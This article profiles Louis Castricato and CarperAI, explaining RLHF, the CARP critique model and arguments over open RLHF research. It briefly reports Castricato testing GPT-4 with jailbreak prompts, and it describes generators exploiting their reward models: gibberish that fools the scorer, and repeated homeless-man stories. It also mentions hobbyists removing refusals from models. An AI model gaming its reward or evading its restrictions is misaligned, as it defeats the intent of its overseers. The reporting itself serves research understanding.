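# Louis Castricato, CarperAI and the case for open RLHF research

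## Who Louis Castricato is and how CarperAI began

Louis Castricato is a computer scientist who co-founded and led CarperAI, a research group that from 2022 wrote free, public software for training language models on human preferences. The group grew out of EleutherAI, a collective of mostly unpaid researchers who organised their work on the chat platform Discord, and it soon joined Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Castricato later co-founded Synth Labs, which makes tools for steering language models, and then Overworld, which builds simulated game worlds. Castricato is Overworld's chief executive.

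CarperAI worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model to score well on a reward learned from human judgements. RLHF is one of the main practical techniques of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. By 2022 OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had all published results with it, but outsiders mostly had access to the resulting models only through a company's interface, or not at all. People in the field disagree about whether such research should be public, largely because they make different guesses about what outsiders would do with the method. CarperAI is relevant to that debate because its members were outsiders who built RLHF tools and gave them away.

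Castricato gave much of his account of those years in one long conversation with the RLHF researcher Nathan Lambert, recorded in February 2024 and published by Interconnects as *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*. In his introduction, Lambert calls Castricato "probably the hidden star of RLHF in the open".

### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes it fluent, but the training doesn't favour a helpful answer over a rude or false one, and nobody can write down a formula for "helpful". RLHF emerged for problems like this that are hard to specify, as Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People can usually pick the better of two answers even when they can't define a good one.

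In December 2022, Castricato, Lambert and two other engineers explained the method to newcomers in Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*. Hugging Face is a company that hosts open models and the software for running them. The method has three steps, starting from a model that has already learned to predict text.

1. Collect comparisons. Suppose the request is to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue. The model writes answer A, a correct paragraph about wavelengths and scattering, and answer B, which explains that sunlight has many colours in it and air bounces the blue around the most. A person picks B. Annotators repeat this for many requests; around 50,000 labelled examples was typical in 2022. They compare answers because direct marks out of ten are noisy: one person's seven is another person's five.

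2. Train a reward model. This is a second model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a single number meant to predict how much people would like the answer. A common recipe turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person prefers B to A:

   P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

If B scores 2.0 and A scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a person chooses B is about 82 percent. Since the person chose B, training widens the gap a little. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no human has read.

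3. Optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake this goes wrong, because the language model can drift into gibberish that happens to fool the reward model. Engineers therefore keep a frozen copy of the original model and subtract a penalty that grows as the new model's word probabilities move away from the copy's. The measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the quantity to maximise is the score minus a constant times the divergence.

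To see what the penalty does, suppose the constant is 0.1 and the other numbers are invented too. A string of cheerful nonsense scores 3.0 but lies 20 units away from anything the original model would write, so it nets 1.0. The plain explanation of the blue sky scores only 2.0 but lies 4 units away, so it nets 1.6. The penalty therefore puts the plain explanation ahead of the nonsense, which would otherwise have won.

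In 2022 the usual algorithm for the third step was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which has the model generate a fresh batch of answers, scores them, and updates the model in a step small enough not to destabilise it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, trains on stored pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one while using the original model as the reference point. It needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers.

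PPO keeps several models running together and has one of them generate text throughout training. Castricato told Interconnects that the average person doesn't have the infrastructure to do PPO well and doesn't want to pay for it, whereas DPO achieves most of the same result with a small fraction of the computing. Anyone who calculates the original model's probabilities in advance can run DPO with about as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning, which hobbyists do on gaming graphics cards. DPO did not exist when Castricato first tried RLHF.

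### From a patched library to a lab

Castricato came to RLHF through an earlier project, CARP, which trained a model to judge how well a written critique fits a passage of a story. At first Castricato valued critiques only as a way to evaluate text. In 2021 Castricato tried using PPO to train a model on that kind of signal. It "was not ready whatsoever", Castricato recalled. There was no infrastructure, and the one obvious tool, a library called TRL for training language models with PPO, was by then "an abandoned library that was very buggy". Castricato added that this was not a criticism of its developer, Leandro von Werra.

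Castricato and a colleague, Alex Havrilla, made a fork of TRL, their own copy of the code to develop separately. They planned only to add support for DeepSpeed, software that spreads the training of a large model over many processors, and then merge the change back into TRL. Castricato said they "had no visions of like Carper or anything like that".

The small patch turned into a full rewrite because TRL did not suit the people Castricato and Havrilla had in mind, engineers at a company or laboratory who wanted to experiment with RLHF on their own machines and perhaps put it to use. The two were in a position to know what such engineers needed because they were working on EleutherAI's cluster of graphics processors and trying to make the best use of it. EleutherAI had experience at that scale, having released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. The model had 20 billion parameters (the adjustable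 numbers inside a network) and was then the largest language model freely available to the public.

They reasoned that software that ran well on EleutherAI's cluster should run on other people's clusters too. Castricato says this idea led to the lab: "So we made Carper AI." The rewritten library became trlX, CarperAI's main product.

This is a founder's recollection from about two years after the event. The technical part is well supported, because the Hugging Face explainer also says trlX began as a fork of TRL, and von Werra, who had every reason to object to a wrong version, was one of the explainer's four authors. The motive is less settled. EleutherAI described a more deliberate beginning in a retrospective written around the start of 2023. According to the retrospective, Castricato finished a research project on preference learning towards the end of 2021, began to feel the limits of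 working from a single Discord channel, and noticed that nobody in open source was attempting anything like InstructGPT, the instruction-following model OpenAI had produced some months before. In mid-spring 2022 Castricato "set out to build CarperAI" to fill the gap.

The two accounts differ on whether CarperAI grew by accident out of a software patch or was planned to fill a gap in the market. Both could be true if the patch came first and the plan followed once the rewrite was under way. That seems the most likely order, though neither account gives a date for the fork.

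The retrospective also helps explain why the project became an organisation. EleutherAI spent April to July 2022 in what its members called an identity crisis. Former leaders had left for other employers, and the remaining members increasingly did their research wherever there was more activity, which reduced activity at EleutherAI further. Maintaining a software library involves a lot of dull work that volunteers would not reliably do unpaid, but CarperAI could offer salaries. Within about eight months it had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers.

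### EleutherAI's lab or Stability's subsidiary

Records differ on which organization CarperAI belonged to. In October 2022 CarperAI announced a plan to release an open instruction-tuned model, a language model further trained to follow users' requests. Its announcement introduced CarperAI as the newest lab within the EleutherAI collective and called EleutherAI its "parent org". Stability AI appeared only at the end of a row of names at the foot. One of the partners, the company Humanloop, announced the same project in almost the same words, but its chief executive, Habib, described CarperAI as "a Stability AI company" and a subsidiary of Stability in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*.

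Both descriptions can be true if EleutherAI was a "parent" only in a loose sense. Through 2022 it was a community on a chat server, so it could hardly have owned a subsidiary. It did not announce that it was forming a non-profit institute until the preface to its retrospective, where it also counted Castricato among the people who had left to start their own organisations. CarperAI got its people, its first cluster and its way of working from EleutherAI. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) called this way of working "science in the open" in *EleutherAI*, a paper Castricato co-wrote. They meant research done wholly in public, which anyone can watch or join at any stage.

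Stability AI, by contrast, was a company that could employ people and take over a lab. Castricato says CarperAI joined Stability shortly after its founding. Lambert suggested in the interview that it probably joined for the computing power, which Castricato neither confirmed nor disputed. Stability also supported EleutherAI's recovery in the second half of 2022 and supplied some of its processors. EleutherAI still lists trlX among its releases and credits the CarperAI team. CarperAI is best described as an EleutherAI spin-off that became part of Stability AI and kept working with its old colleagues.

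Castricato's titles are easier to reconcile because they belong to different employers and years. The biography printed with *trlX* (Castricato, 2023), a one-page conference abstract, lists the earlier posts as team lead at CarperAI and head of large language models (LLMs) at Stability AI. "Co-founder" fairly describes Castricato's role at the start, since Castricato says "we" and names Havrilla as partner in the fork, though EleutherAI credits Castricato alone with starting the lab.

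| When | What Castricato was doing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Tries PPO for work on critiques, without success | Interconnects |
| Late 2021 | Finishes a preference-learning project at EleutherAI | EleutherAI |
| Mid-spring 2022 | Starts building CarperAI | EleutherAI |
| October 2022 | Leads CarperAI as it releases trlX; signs a paper from EleutherAI and Brown University | CarperAI; Phang and colleagues |
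| Until summer 2023 | Works at Stability AI, which CarperAI has joined | Interconnects |
| Summer 2023 | Leaves Stability AI and returns to EleutherAI | Interconnects |
| December 2023 | Research scientist at EleutherAI, working on RLHF infrastructure | Castricato |

The reason Castricato gave for leaving Stability was a wish to be an engineer again, with days spent writing code.

### After CarperAI

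Castricato's return to EleutherAI led within months to another company, Synth Labs. It began as an EleutherAI project by Castricato, Nathan Lile and Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, Metz (2024) reported in *Microsoft, ex-Google CEO back startup that aims to make AI systems work* when the firm announced its plans in February 2024. Castricato and Lile founded the company with Francis deSouza, former chief executive of the biotechnology company Illumina, and Biderman became an adviser. Microsoft's venture fund and Eric Schmidt's First Spark Ventures invested an undisclosed sum. Synth Labs aimed to build software, some of it open source, to check whether a company's language models behave as the company intends and correct them when they do not. In an early paper, Castricato, Lile and Biderman trained a chatbot to steer away from one topic and towards another, using a dataset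 generated by other models.

In 2025 Castricato co-wrote papers on mathematical training data and on reasoning in language models, and then left the subject. "We basically have passed the point of doing real fundamental LLM research," Castricato said in Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026). The article reported that Castricato had quit the doctorate at Brown and started Overworld in 2025. The company was previously called Wayfarer Labs, and some profiles of Castricato still use that name. Overworld (2026) gave both names in a January press release, and in April Overworld (2026) identified Castricato as co-founder and chief executive. The company makes world models, which generate an environment frame by frame as a player moves through it. For *COMBAT*, an Overworld research project that Castricato co-authored, Agarwal, Singh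 and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on about seven hours of the fighting game Tekken 3. They gave it only the first player's button presses, and it learned to generate an opponent that blocks and hits back.

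## Story generation and learning from critics' comments

Before CarperAI, Castricato researched computer-generated stories, mostly how to tell whether they make sense. In 2021 language models wrote fluent sentences, but their stories tended to stop making sense as they went on. The usual automatic scores were little help. BLEU, for example, counts the word sequences a text shares with a reference text, and a good new story may share none. Researchers therefore paid people to rate stories, but this was expensive, and raters could mean different things by "coherent", from correct grammar to a plot that holds together.

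### Measuring whether readers agree

The theory came first, in *Towards a Model-Theoretic View of Narratives* (Castricato, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), which borrowed from model theory, a branch of logic that studies which worlds make a set of sentences true. The paper gives the example of two sentences, "Jay wears blue" and "Ali plays cards with Jay." Neither sentence describes Ali's clothes, so they fit infinitely many worlds, including ones where Ali wears blue and ones where Ali doesn't. A reader has a set of such worlds in mind, and each new event rules some of them out.

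This suggests a way to define coherence. If a story hangs together, different readers should end up with similar worlds and give the same answers to questions about it. If it contradicts itself, they have to guess. Castricato, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Fabula Entropy Indexing*, turned the idea into a test. (The fabula is the full set of events in a story's world, much of which readers have to infer.) Readers answer true-or-false questions about a story, and the score depends only on how much they disagree, so nobody needs to know the right answers. If a share p of readers answers "true", the disagreement on that question is

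H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the story's score is the average over its questions. When nine readers in ten agree, H is 0.47. When they split evenly, it is 1, the maximum.

Some of the questions concern fixed facts, such as the height of a character whom the story calls short but who hits their head on a doorframe. Others concern how one event leads to the next, as when someone needs a bath and so goes for a run. To check the method, the team took nine coherent stories for each kind of question and made damaged copies. In one set, helpers replaced adjectives and adverbs with their opposites. In the other, the team shuffled the plot points, so that a burglar, for example, might get away with a crime before being born. Across 180 readers, the damaged copies produced more disagreement on average than the originals.

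That supports the idea, though only for stories of ten sentences or fewer, and the team reported no significance test. The score also can't distinguish a muddled story from a deliberately ambiguous one, because readers would disagree about both.

*Automated Story Generation as Question-Answering* (Castricato, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) then applied the test to EDGAR, a story generator that writes backwards. Given an ending, EDGAR works out what a character might have wanted or needed, turns that into a "why" question, generates possible answers and puts the best one in front of the story so far. Another 180 readers disagreed less about EDGAR's stories than about those of an ordinary language model that had also learned to write backwards, with entropy 15.9 percent lower. To make that comparison, the team had to pay someone to write seven questions for each of 33 stories and then recruit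 the readers.

A researcher can have people judge stories once, at the end of a project, but doing so throughout training is impractical because the model needs a score for every story it generates. CARP was an attempt to produce these scores automatically.

### How CARP scores a story

In *Cut the CARP*, Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained CARP (Contrastive Authoring and Reviewing Pairing) on critics' comments about particular passages of unpublished stories. Their Story-Critique dataset pairs 1,378,696 critiques with the passages they refer to, from more than 80,000 stories. A classifier rated 32 percent of the comments positive, against 67 percent in a comparable public collection. The negative comments were about twice as long as the positive ones, which suggests that a model could learn more from them.

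Critics often quote the sentence they are complaining about, so a model could match a critique to its passage by looking for shared words, without learning anything about criticism. To prevent this, the team replaced quotations of four words or more with a placeholder. Names provided the same kind of clue and could also identify the writers, so a program swapped them for generic ones. The team also dropped about 75,000 pairs in which the passage or the critique was under eight characters long, such as comments that just said "lol".

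CARP has two encoders, one for passages and one for critiques. Each is a network that turns a text into a list of 2,048 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in 2,048-dimensional space. The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training adjusts the encoders so that the arrows for a passage and its own critique point roughly the same way. The design follows CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions.

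Each training step takes a batch of n pairs and computes the similarity of every passage to every critique. It multiplies the similarities by a number t, which the model also learns, and treats each passage as a multiple-choice question: which of these n critiques belongs to it? If s(i, j) is t times the similarity of passage i and critique j, the loss for passage i is

loss(i) = −ln [ e^s(i,i) / (e^s(i,1) + e^s(i,2) + … + e^s(i,n)) ]

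The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right critique, so the loss approaches zero as that probability approaches one. The same calculation then runs the other way, with each critique as the question and the passages as the choices. The batch's loss is the average of the losses in the two directions.

Here is a batch of three with invented similarities. The right pairs lie on the diagonal.

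| | "This is so sad" | "I lost track of who was where" | "Show, don't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funeral | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Car chase | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Quarrel at dinner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

With t = 4, the funeral's scaled scores are 3.2, 0.4 and 1.2, so its own critique gets a probability of 24.53 / 29.34 = 0.836, and the loss is −ln 0.836 = 0.18. The car chase's probability is only 0.53 and its loss is 0.63, because "Show, don't tell" scores almost as high as the right critique. The quarrel's loss is 0.33, and the three losses average 0.38. The losses for the columns are 0.14, 0.46 and 0.50, which average 0.37. The loss for the whole batch is about 0.37, compared with ln 3, or 1.10, for random guessing. If training lowers the similarity between the car chase and "Show, don't tell" from 0.5 to 0.1, the batch loss falls to 0.28.

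"Show, don't tell" may be a fair comment on the car chase, but the loss counts it as wrong because the critic wrote it about the quarrel. CARP's real batches held 2,048 pairs, and stock phrases like this one probably turned up in many of them.

Once trained, CARP needs no new examples to assess a new quality. Someone writes a critique, such as "This is really depressing", and CARP returns its similarity to the passage. The team averaged over four paraphrases of each critique to make the result depend less on exact wording.

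### How closely CARP matched readers

Shahbuland Matiana built and trained the model, JR Smith assembled the data, and Stella Biderman negotiated its use and led the writing. Castricato, the fourth author, ran the evaluation and oversaw the project.

The evaluation used seven short stories from colleagues who didn't know CARP. Two hundred people read three stories each. For each story, they picked an average of 3.2 reviews from the same list of nine, which included "This kind of drags on" and "Could use more visual imagery". The team rescaled the votes for each story into nine shares that add up to one, and did the same with each model's scores.

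Matiana and colleagues compared CARP with three versions of GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. They trained the first further on the Story-Critique data, gave the second a prompt with two sample critiques, and gave the third the nine reviews as a multiple-choice question. They measured how closely each model matched the readers by cosine similarity, where higher is better, and by KL divergence, where lower is better. CARP matched the readers more closely than GPT-J did, and the larger versions of CARP did better than the smaller ones. The largest, with 715 million parameters, reached a cosine similarity of 0.9 in some cases. The GPT-J version trained on the critiques did worst of the three, so the data alone can't explain CARP's lead.

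The 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds, because none of the nine shares can be negative, so a model that rated every review equally would score at least 0.33 on any story. Seven stories is also a very small sample. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) test judges of creative writing on 2,480 pairs of stories, and they still say it is unclear how reliable off-the-shelf language models are as judges.

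Castricato, whose master's degree was in human evaluation, made much the same point to Interconnects. Castricato said the claim was only that CARP reflected human preferences on a "very very carefully created test set" and perhaps on a slightly bigger one. A few toy examples could not show that it did so everywhere.

Other details in the interview don't match the paper. Castricato recalled using about a million stories and edits to them. The paper has some 80,000 stories and no edits, but more than a million critiques, which is probably where the figure comes from. Castricato also recalled a very high Spearman coefficient, a measure of whether two rankings agree, and said it was well above the result from a "value head", a small scoring layer on top of a language model. The paper reports neither. Castricato was speaking from memory more than two years later and may have been thinking of another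 experiment, so the published measures are more reliable.

### Using CARP as a reward

A model that scores stories can also help to train one that writes them. In *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022) used CARP as the reward for PPO, which they ran with the TRL library. They trained a GPT-2 model with 750 million parameters that had already been trained on five-sentence stories about everyday events. Given the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of a story, the model wrote up to 60 more. CARP then compared the result with a written target, for instance that the story should have a lot of imagery. The reward was the similarity between the two, minus the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. Nobody compared GPT-2's outputs during training, so the human judgement came entirely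 from comments that critics had made on other stories for other reasons.

Training often went wrong. With some targets, GPT-2 exploited the reward and its output collapsed, while with others it learned nothing. Castricato and colleagues blamed the reward, because CARP gave many texts middling scores, which left PPO with little signal to separate better attempts from worse ones.

The paper's appendix illustrates what an exploited reward looks like. It prints ten stories from the generator trained with plain CARP to write about a "good" main character, and five mention a homeless man or a homeless shelter. Helping a homeless man is a good deed, so such stories presumably scored well and the generator repeated the theme. In one of the five, the man dies and nobody does anything good.

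To repair the reward, the team first sorted the critiques into kinds. A clustering program grouped critiques whose vectors lay close together and found 91 groups, but it could not place half of the critiques. The researchers named each group after reading samples from it, merged duplicates (two groups were about humour) and discarded unclear groups. They kept six that lay well apart: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting.

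They then replaced the written target with a learned one, using Context Optimization (CoOp), a technique others had designed for models like CLIP. The critique encoder receives a short series of vectors instead of a phrase about imagery, and training adjusts these vectors until CARP separates the six kinds as well as it can. The repaired model, CARP CoOp, needed only about 1,000 examples of each kind.

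Some invented numbers show why this helps. Plain CARP might give a vivid passage a similarity of 0.41 to the imagery target and a flat passage 0.38, a very faint signal. CARP CoOp divides probability among six labels, and might give the vivid passage 0.8 for imagery and the flat one 0.1, a large enough gap for PPO to work with.

The team also made a version for moral character, with the labels good, neutral and evil. Its examples started from a public collection of short moral tales, but GPT-J wrote and labelled the 17,157 training passages, so this reward relied less on human critics.

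### What readers recognised

The team recruited 25 people, each of whom read 44 passages and chose the label that fitted best, either from the six topics or from good, neutral and evil. The passages came from four systems:

- GeDi, which uses a second model to shift GPT-2's word probabilities towards a topic
- NeoX, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX with the target written into its prompt
- CARP, the small GPT-2 after PPO with the original CARP reward
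- CARP CoOp, the same GPT-2 after PPO with the repaired reward

The table gives the share of answers in which readers picked the intended label. The last column is what guessing would achieve.

| Labels | GeDi | NeoX | CARP | CARP CoOp | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.371 | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.615 | 0.167 |
| Character alignment | 0.561 | 0.460 | 0.506 | 0.675 | 0.333 |

CARP CoOp came first in both rows, although NeoX was more than 20 times as large. It lost on only one topic, religion. Plain CARP also beat NeoX on both averages but fell behind GeDi on character, where the repair put CARP CoOp ahead.

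A high number means that readers could tell what the system was meant to produce. Readers weren't asked whether the story was better, so the abstract goes beyond what the study measured when it describes the CARP CoOp generator as "preferred" over the larger model. One of the generator's imagery passages describes a creature with a "palpifer-like body" that turns everything around it to "a damnable criseness", which most readers would tick as "imagery" even though few would call it good writing.

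The comparison also favoured CARP CoOp. Each of its generators had been trained for a single label, while NeoX was a general model that might or might not follow its prompt. When the target was a neutral character, NeoX once broke off its story and produced a multiple-choice exam question. CARP also separated the six topics easily, so Castricato and colleagues called their results an upper bound of sorts. Twenty-five people each read 44 of the 720 passages the four systems had produced, so each passage got only about one and a half readings on average.

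### The private dataset

In early experiments, CARP often confused extreme violence with humour. This may have been because critics had joked about violent scenes, or because of a fault in the training. Outsiders couldn't go through the comments to find out, because the dataset stayed private.

The story writers did not want their full texts published, and the stories' hosts wanted to stay anonymous. An early version of Matiana and colleagues' paper had promised to release the anonymised data anyway. After further talks, the team left that decision to the hosts. In 2022, Castricato and colleagues reported that the data was still not public, for licensing reasons. They also wrote that CARP undoubtedly had biases, which they could not feasibly explore.

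EleutherAI's open-source *magiCARP* contains the code for training CARP and for the CoOp repair, and EleutherAI lists the model among its releases. Outsiders could therefore repeat the method with their own data, but they could not trace CARP's scores back to the critics who shaped them.

### The claim to have been first

Castricato told Interconnects that *Cut the CARP* was the first paper on critiques and revisions, and later in the same conversation that it was the first or second, about a month ahead of one from OpenAI. *Cut the CARP* appeared in October 2021. The 2022 storytelling paper cites two other papers on learning from written criticism, and both came out more than a month later. *Training Language Models with Natural Language Feedback*, by Scheurer and colleagues, followed six months after CARP, in April 2022, and OpenAI's *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*,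 by Saunders and colleagues, followed eight months after CARP, in June 2022.

That is a good case for calling it "one of the first papers", as Castricato also did, but only with respect to critiques. CARP matched comments to passages. It neither learned from revisions, meaning rewritten texts, nor produced any. The only model in the paper that wrote comments was the GPT-J model trained on the critiques, and its comments were not very perceptive. Given a story in which a woman sets off in a sports car and arrives on a motorcycle, it suggested a cut because the pace was slow and didn't mention the change of vehicle.

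## The argument for open RLHF research and the objections to it

In October 2022, a week after releasing trlX, CarperAI announced that it would train an instruction-tuned model and give it away. EleutherAI and Multi, a business automation startup, would do the training. Scale AI and Humanloop would help collect the human feedback, and Hugging Face would host the model. OpenAI had already built an instruction-tuned model, InstructGPT, but CarperAI complained that such models were "either locked behind APIs or not released". An API (application programming interface) lets customers send text to a model and receive its answers without seeing or changing the model.

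CarperAI wanted to do for these models what Stable Diffusion had done for image generation. Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion for free in August, and by October more than 200,000 developers had downloaded it, according to company figures cited in TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models*. CarperAI expected its own release to help academics, independent researchers and startups, few of whom could build a model of this size themselves.

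CarperAI also presented RLHF as a safety measure. Language models can spread misinformation and reinforce social biases, and CarperAI wrote that RLHF "dramatically reduces these risks", but gave no figure. Two months later, Castricato and co-authors wrote more cautiously in a Hugging Face explainer that models trained this way "can still output harmful or factually inaccurate text". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, and that people trusted and preferred the flattering models. RLHF rewards what people prefer, so it may make models more flattering.

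The explainer also pointed out that a typical set of preference labels cost more than most academic labs could afford, and that only one large public dataset existed for general language models. That dataset came from Anthropic, so anyone who relied on it also took on Anthropic's choices about what to ask and whom.

### Castricato's case for openness

Castricato's arguments come mostly from the February 2024 conversation with Interconnects. One is that outsiders can't do lasting research on a model they reach only through an API. Castricato had been studying safety with Stella Biderman by sending GPT-4 jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Each time Castricato found one that worked, there was about a week to redo all the results before OpenAI blocked it. Anyone who tried to repeat the experiment a month later would have been testing a different system,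 which wouldn't happen with a downloaded model.

Castricato also argued that the preferences collected by a few firms reflect a narrow group of people. As an example, Castricato recalled discussing Anthropic's public dataset in an old Discord chat with an EleutherAI member who was, as far as Castricato remembered, South African. Castricato said that a great deal in the data would identify someone as American but nothing would identify anyone as South African. Castricato blamed the prompts, which well-meaning people in San Francisco had presumably written about things that mattered to them. Castricato said that no paper had come of the discussion.

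A friend in South Korea had described a related problem. Some labs train models on a "constitution", a written list of principles, and hardly anyone had worked out what a good one for Korean users would contain. Any such work was kept inside large companies such as Naver and Samsung. With open data and tools, researchers outside those companies could attempt that work.

The remaining argument is about tracing a model's behaviour back to its training. Google had just been embarrassed by Gemini, which forced diversity into pictures of historical scenes. Castricato recalled that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had once silently added demographic words to users' requests, so a picture of a person holding a sign might have the word "black" on the sign. He called this a hack that achieved most of the effect with very little work, and said the proper, "auditable" way was to balance the training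 data.

Repairing a model afterwards is hard because nobody knows which preferences caused which behaviour. Castricato had trained several models on the same RLHF dataset, each time leaving out a different random 10 percent. The models behaved differently, but Castricato could hardly measure the differences, let alone say which missing examples had caused them.

Synth Labs turned this argument into a product. Castricato described it to Interconnects as an auditable platform that would show customers each step of a model's alignment and where the model still failed. In press remarks Metz reported the same month, Castricato said the goal was to democratise access to tools that evaluate and align models automatically. CarperAI's announcement had also used the word "democratise", but the beneficiaries were now companies. Castricato told Interconnects that companies use "alignment" to mean a model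 that serves their business objectives, follows the rules and doesn't cause a public relations disaster. A company that buys an audit for those purposes can keep the findings to itself.

### Misuse, and audits without release

The obvious objection to releasing models is that anyone can use them. Will McKeon-White, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget in 2022 that open-source projects were very effective at getting more people to test a model but needed oversight to keep bad actors from misusing it.

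CarperAI's claim that RLHF reduces risk doesn't fully answer this, because people who have a model's weights (the numbers it learned) can retrain it. By 2024 hobbyists were publishing "uncensored" models. Lambert told Interconnects that his team had looked for one that never refused a request, and the closest they found still refused 10 or 20 percent of the time. Castricato argued in the same conversation that a model with no refusals is always useful for safety research, but such a model would also be useful to criminals.

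In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues take a middle position. They want companies to disclose how they chose and trained their raters, how they selected examples, how the reward model handles disagreement, what their tests and audits found, and how they plan to catch failures after release. They accept that publishing some details could spread dangerous capabilities, and propose that companies show those details privately to outside auditors instead.

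Audits would address part of Castricato's argument. An auditor could find out that San Francisco engineers had written most of the prompts. But an audit report wouldn't give a researcher in Seoul the data to train a Korean model, and an outsider with a new idea for a safety test would still need the company's permission.

It is also hard to publish a method while holding back the model. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) came with the constitutions, code and test prompts for its experiments but not the trained weights. Anyone with enough computing power can use the scripts to regenerate the weights.

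The disagreement is about how much more a released model helps someone who wants to do harm than the models that person can already use through an API. An experiment could measure this by giving similar groups the same simulated harmful task, some with open models and RLHF tools and others with only API access. There would be little reason to withhold the tools if the groups using them did no better, but private audits would seem wiser if those groups did much better. Neither CarperAI nor McKeon-White offered such evidence.

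### Safety tests that stop working

Castricato also conceded that once researchers publish a safety test, developers train their models to pass it, and the result is "a useless stack of papers" that no longer shows whether a model is safe. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

Rankings based on public votes have the same problem. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) lists "systemic gaming" among their flaws and introduces an alternative called HUMAINE, in which people talk to two unnamed models and say which they prefer. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, runs HUMAINE. In *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers data up to June 2026, the company publishes its rankings and describes its methods but withholds the conversations so that developers can't train on them.

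That compromise would also work for safety tests. Lambert suggested something similar in the interview, which was to keep a set of original questions secret and publish new variations every week. Researchers could find out how much secrecy is needed by testing the same series of models on a published set of questions and an equally hard secret set. If scores rose faster on the published set, developers would be tuning their models to those questions.

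### Whose preferences

Lambert doubted that open projects would represent people better than companies do. Their contributors are people who have access to the models and are willing to spend 20 minutes choosing between answers. "The whole world isn't involved in this process," he said, and Castricato agreed.

Castricato's main published evidence was *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), a paper that had come out a few days before the interview. Castricato summarised it as showing that most aligned models have the preferences of Western men, but Ryan, Held and Yang didn't test gender. They compared models before and after alignment on 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Every alignment procedure they tested moved the models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. There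 was no such shift relative to Brazil, Germany or Australia.

They also had models read transcripts of a word-guessing game and guess the secret word. Before alignment, the models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian English. One round of training, which taught the model to imitate example answers, raised accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English but only 15 for Indian English. The preference training that followed changed much less, so collecting preferences from more countries would not have closed most of the gap.

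These results don't show that openness helps, because all four of the finished chat models had downloadable weights. Preference training for three of them used GPT-4's judgements and no human raters.

Casper and colleagues report that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi. But OpenAI had selected its raters partly for agreement with its own researchers, so the researchers could pass on their views to raters on another continent. That fits Castricato's explanation, which blamed the people who write the prompts.

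HUMAINE raises a more basic doubt about whether demographic groups are the right thing to balance. In nearly 49,000 decisive votes from people in Britain and the United States, Prolific found that some people tend to prefer one answer in every respect, while others decide based on one quality or accept a trade-off. These habits persist from one comparison to the next, but age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1 percent of the variation in how people judge.

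Group differences can still change a ranking. Suppose that 52 percent of Americans and 48 percent of Britons prefer model A to model B. Knowing a person's nationality would barely help predict their vote, but with thousands of votes, A would win in the US and lose in Britain. Some models do rank three or four places higher in one country than in the other. In an earlier summary, *Product Updates*, Prolific called age the largest source of disagreement about models.

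The 1 percent figure therefore weakens the case for recruiting a few more people from each group and averaging their votes. It doesn't cover South Korea or Nigeria, where Prolific collected no votes. It is also based on everyday conversations, and people who agree on which travel advice is better may disagree about religion or children's duties to their parents.

In newer work on values, researchers mostly share Castricato's concern. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) describes early work on RLHF and DPO as often having a Western cultural perspective. Researchers have also begun to write the local tests that Castricato found missing, such as *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (2026), which tests models on dilemmas based on Indonesia's state philosophy.

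Researchers could test this directly by giving the same prompts and answers to raters in San Francisco, Seoul and Lagos, training a separate reward model on each city's choices, and measuring how often the three models rank the answers differently. Repeating the test with prompts written in each city would show whether the differences come more from the raters or the prompts.

### Letting users adjust the model

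Even a perfectly representative group of raters would leave a problem, because ordinary RLHF turns their disagreements into one score. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to a divisive question and 40 percent prefer answer B. A reward model that matches those percentages scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the best solution multiplies the original odds of A over B by

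e^(score gap / constant)

If the constant that sets the strength of the penalty is 0.1 and the original model gave the two answers equally often, the new odds are e^4.05, or about 57 to 1. The model now gives the answer that 60% of people prefer about 98% of the time.

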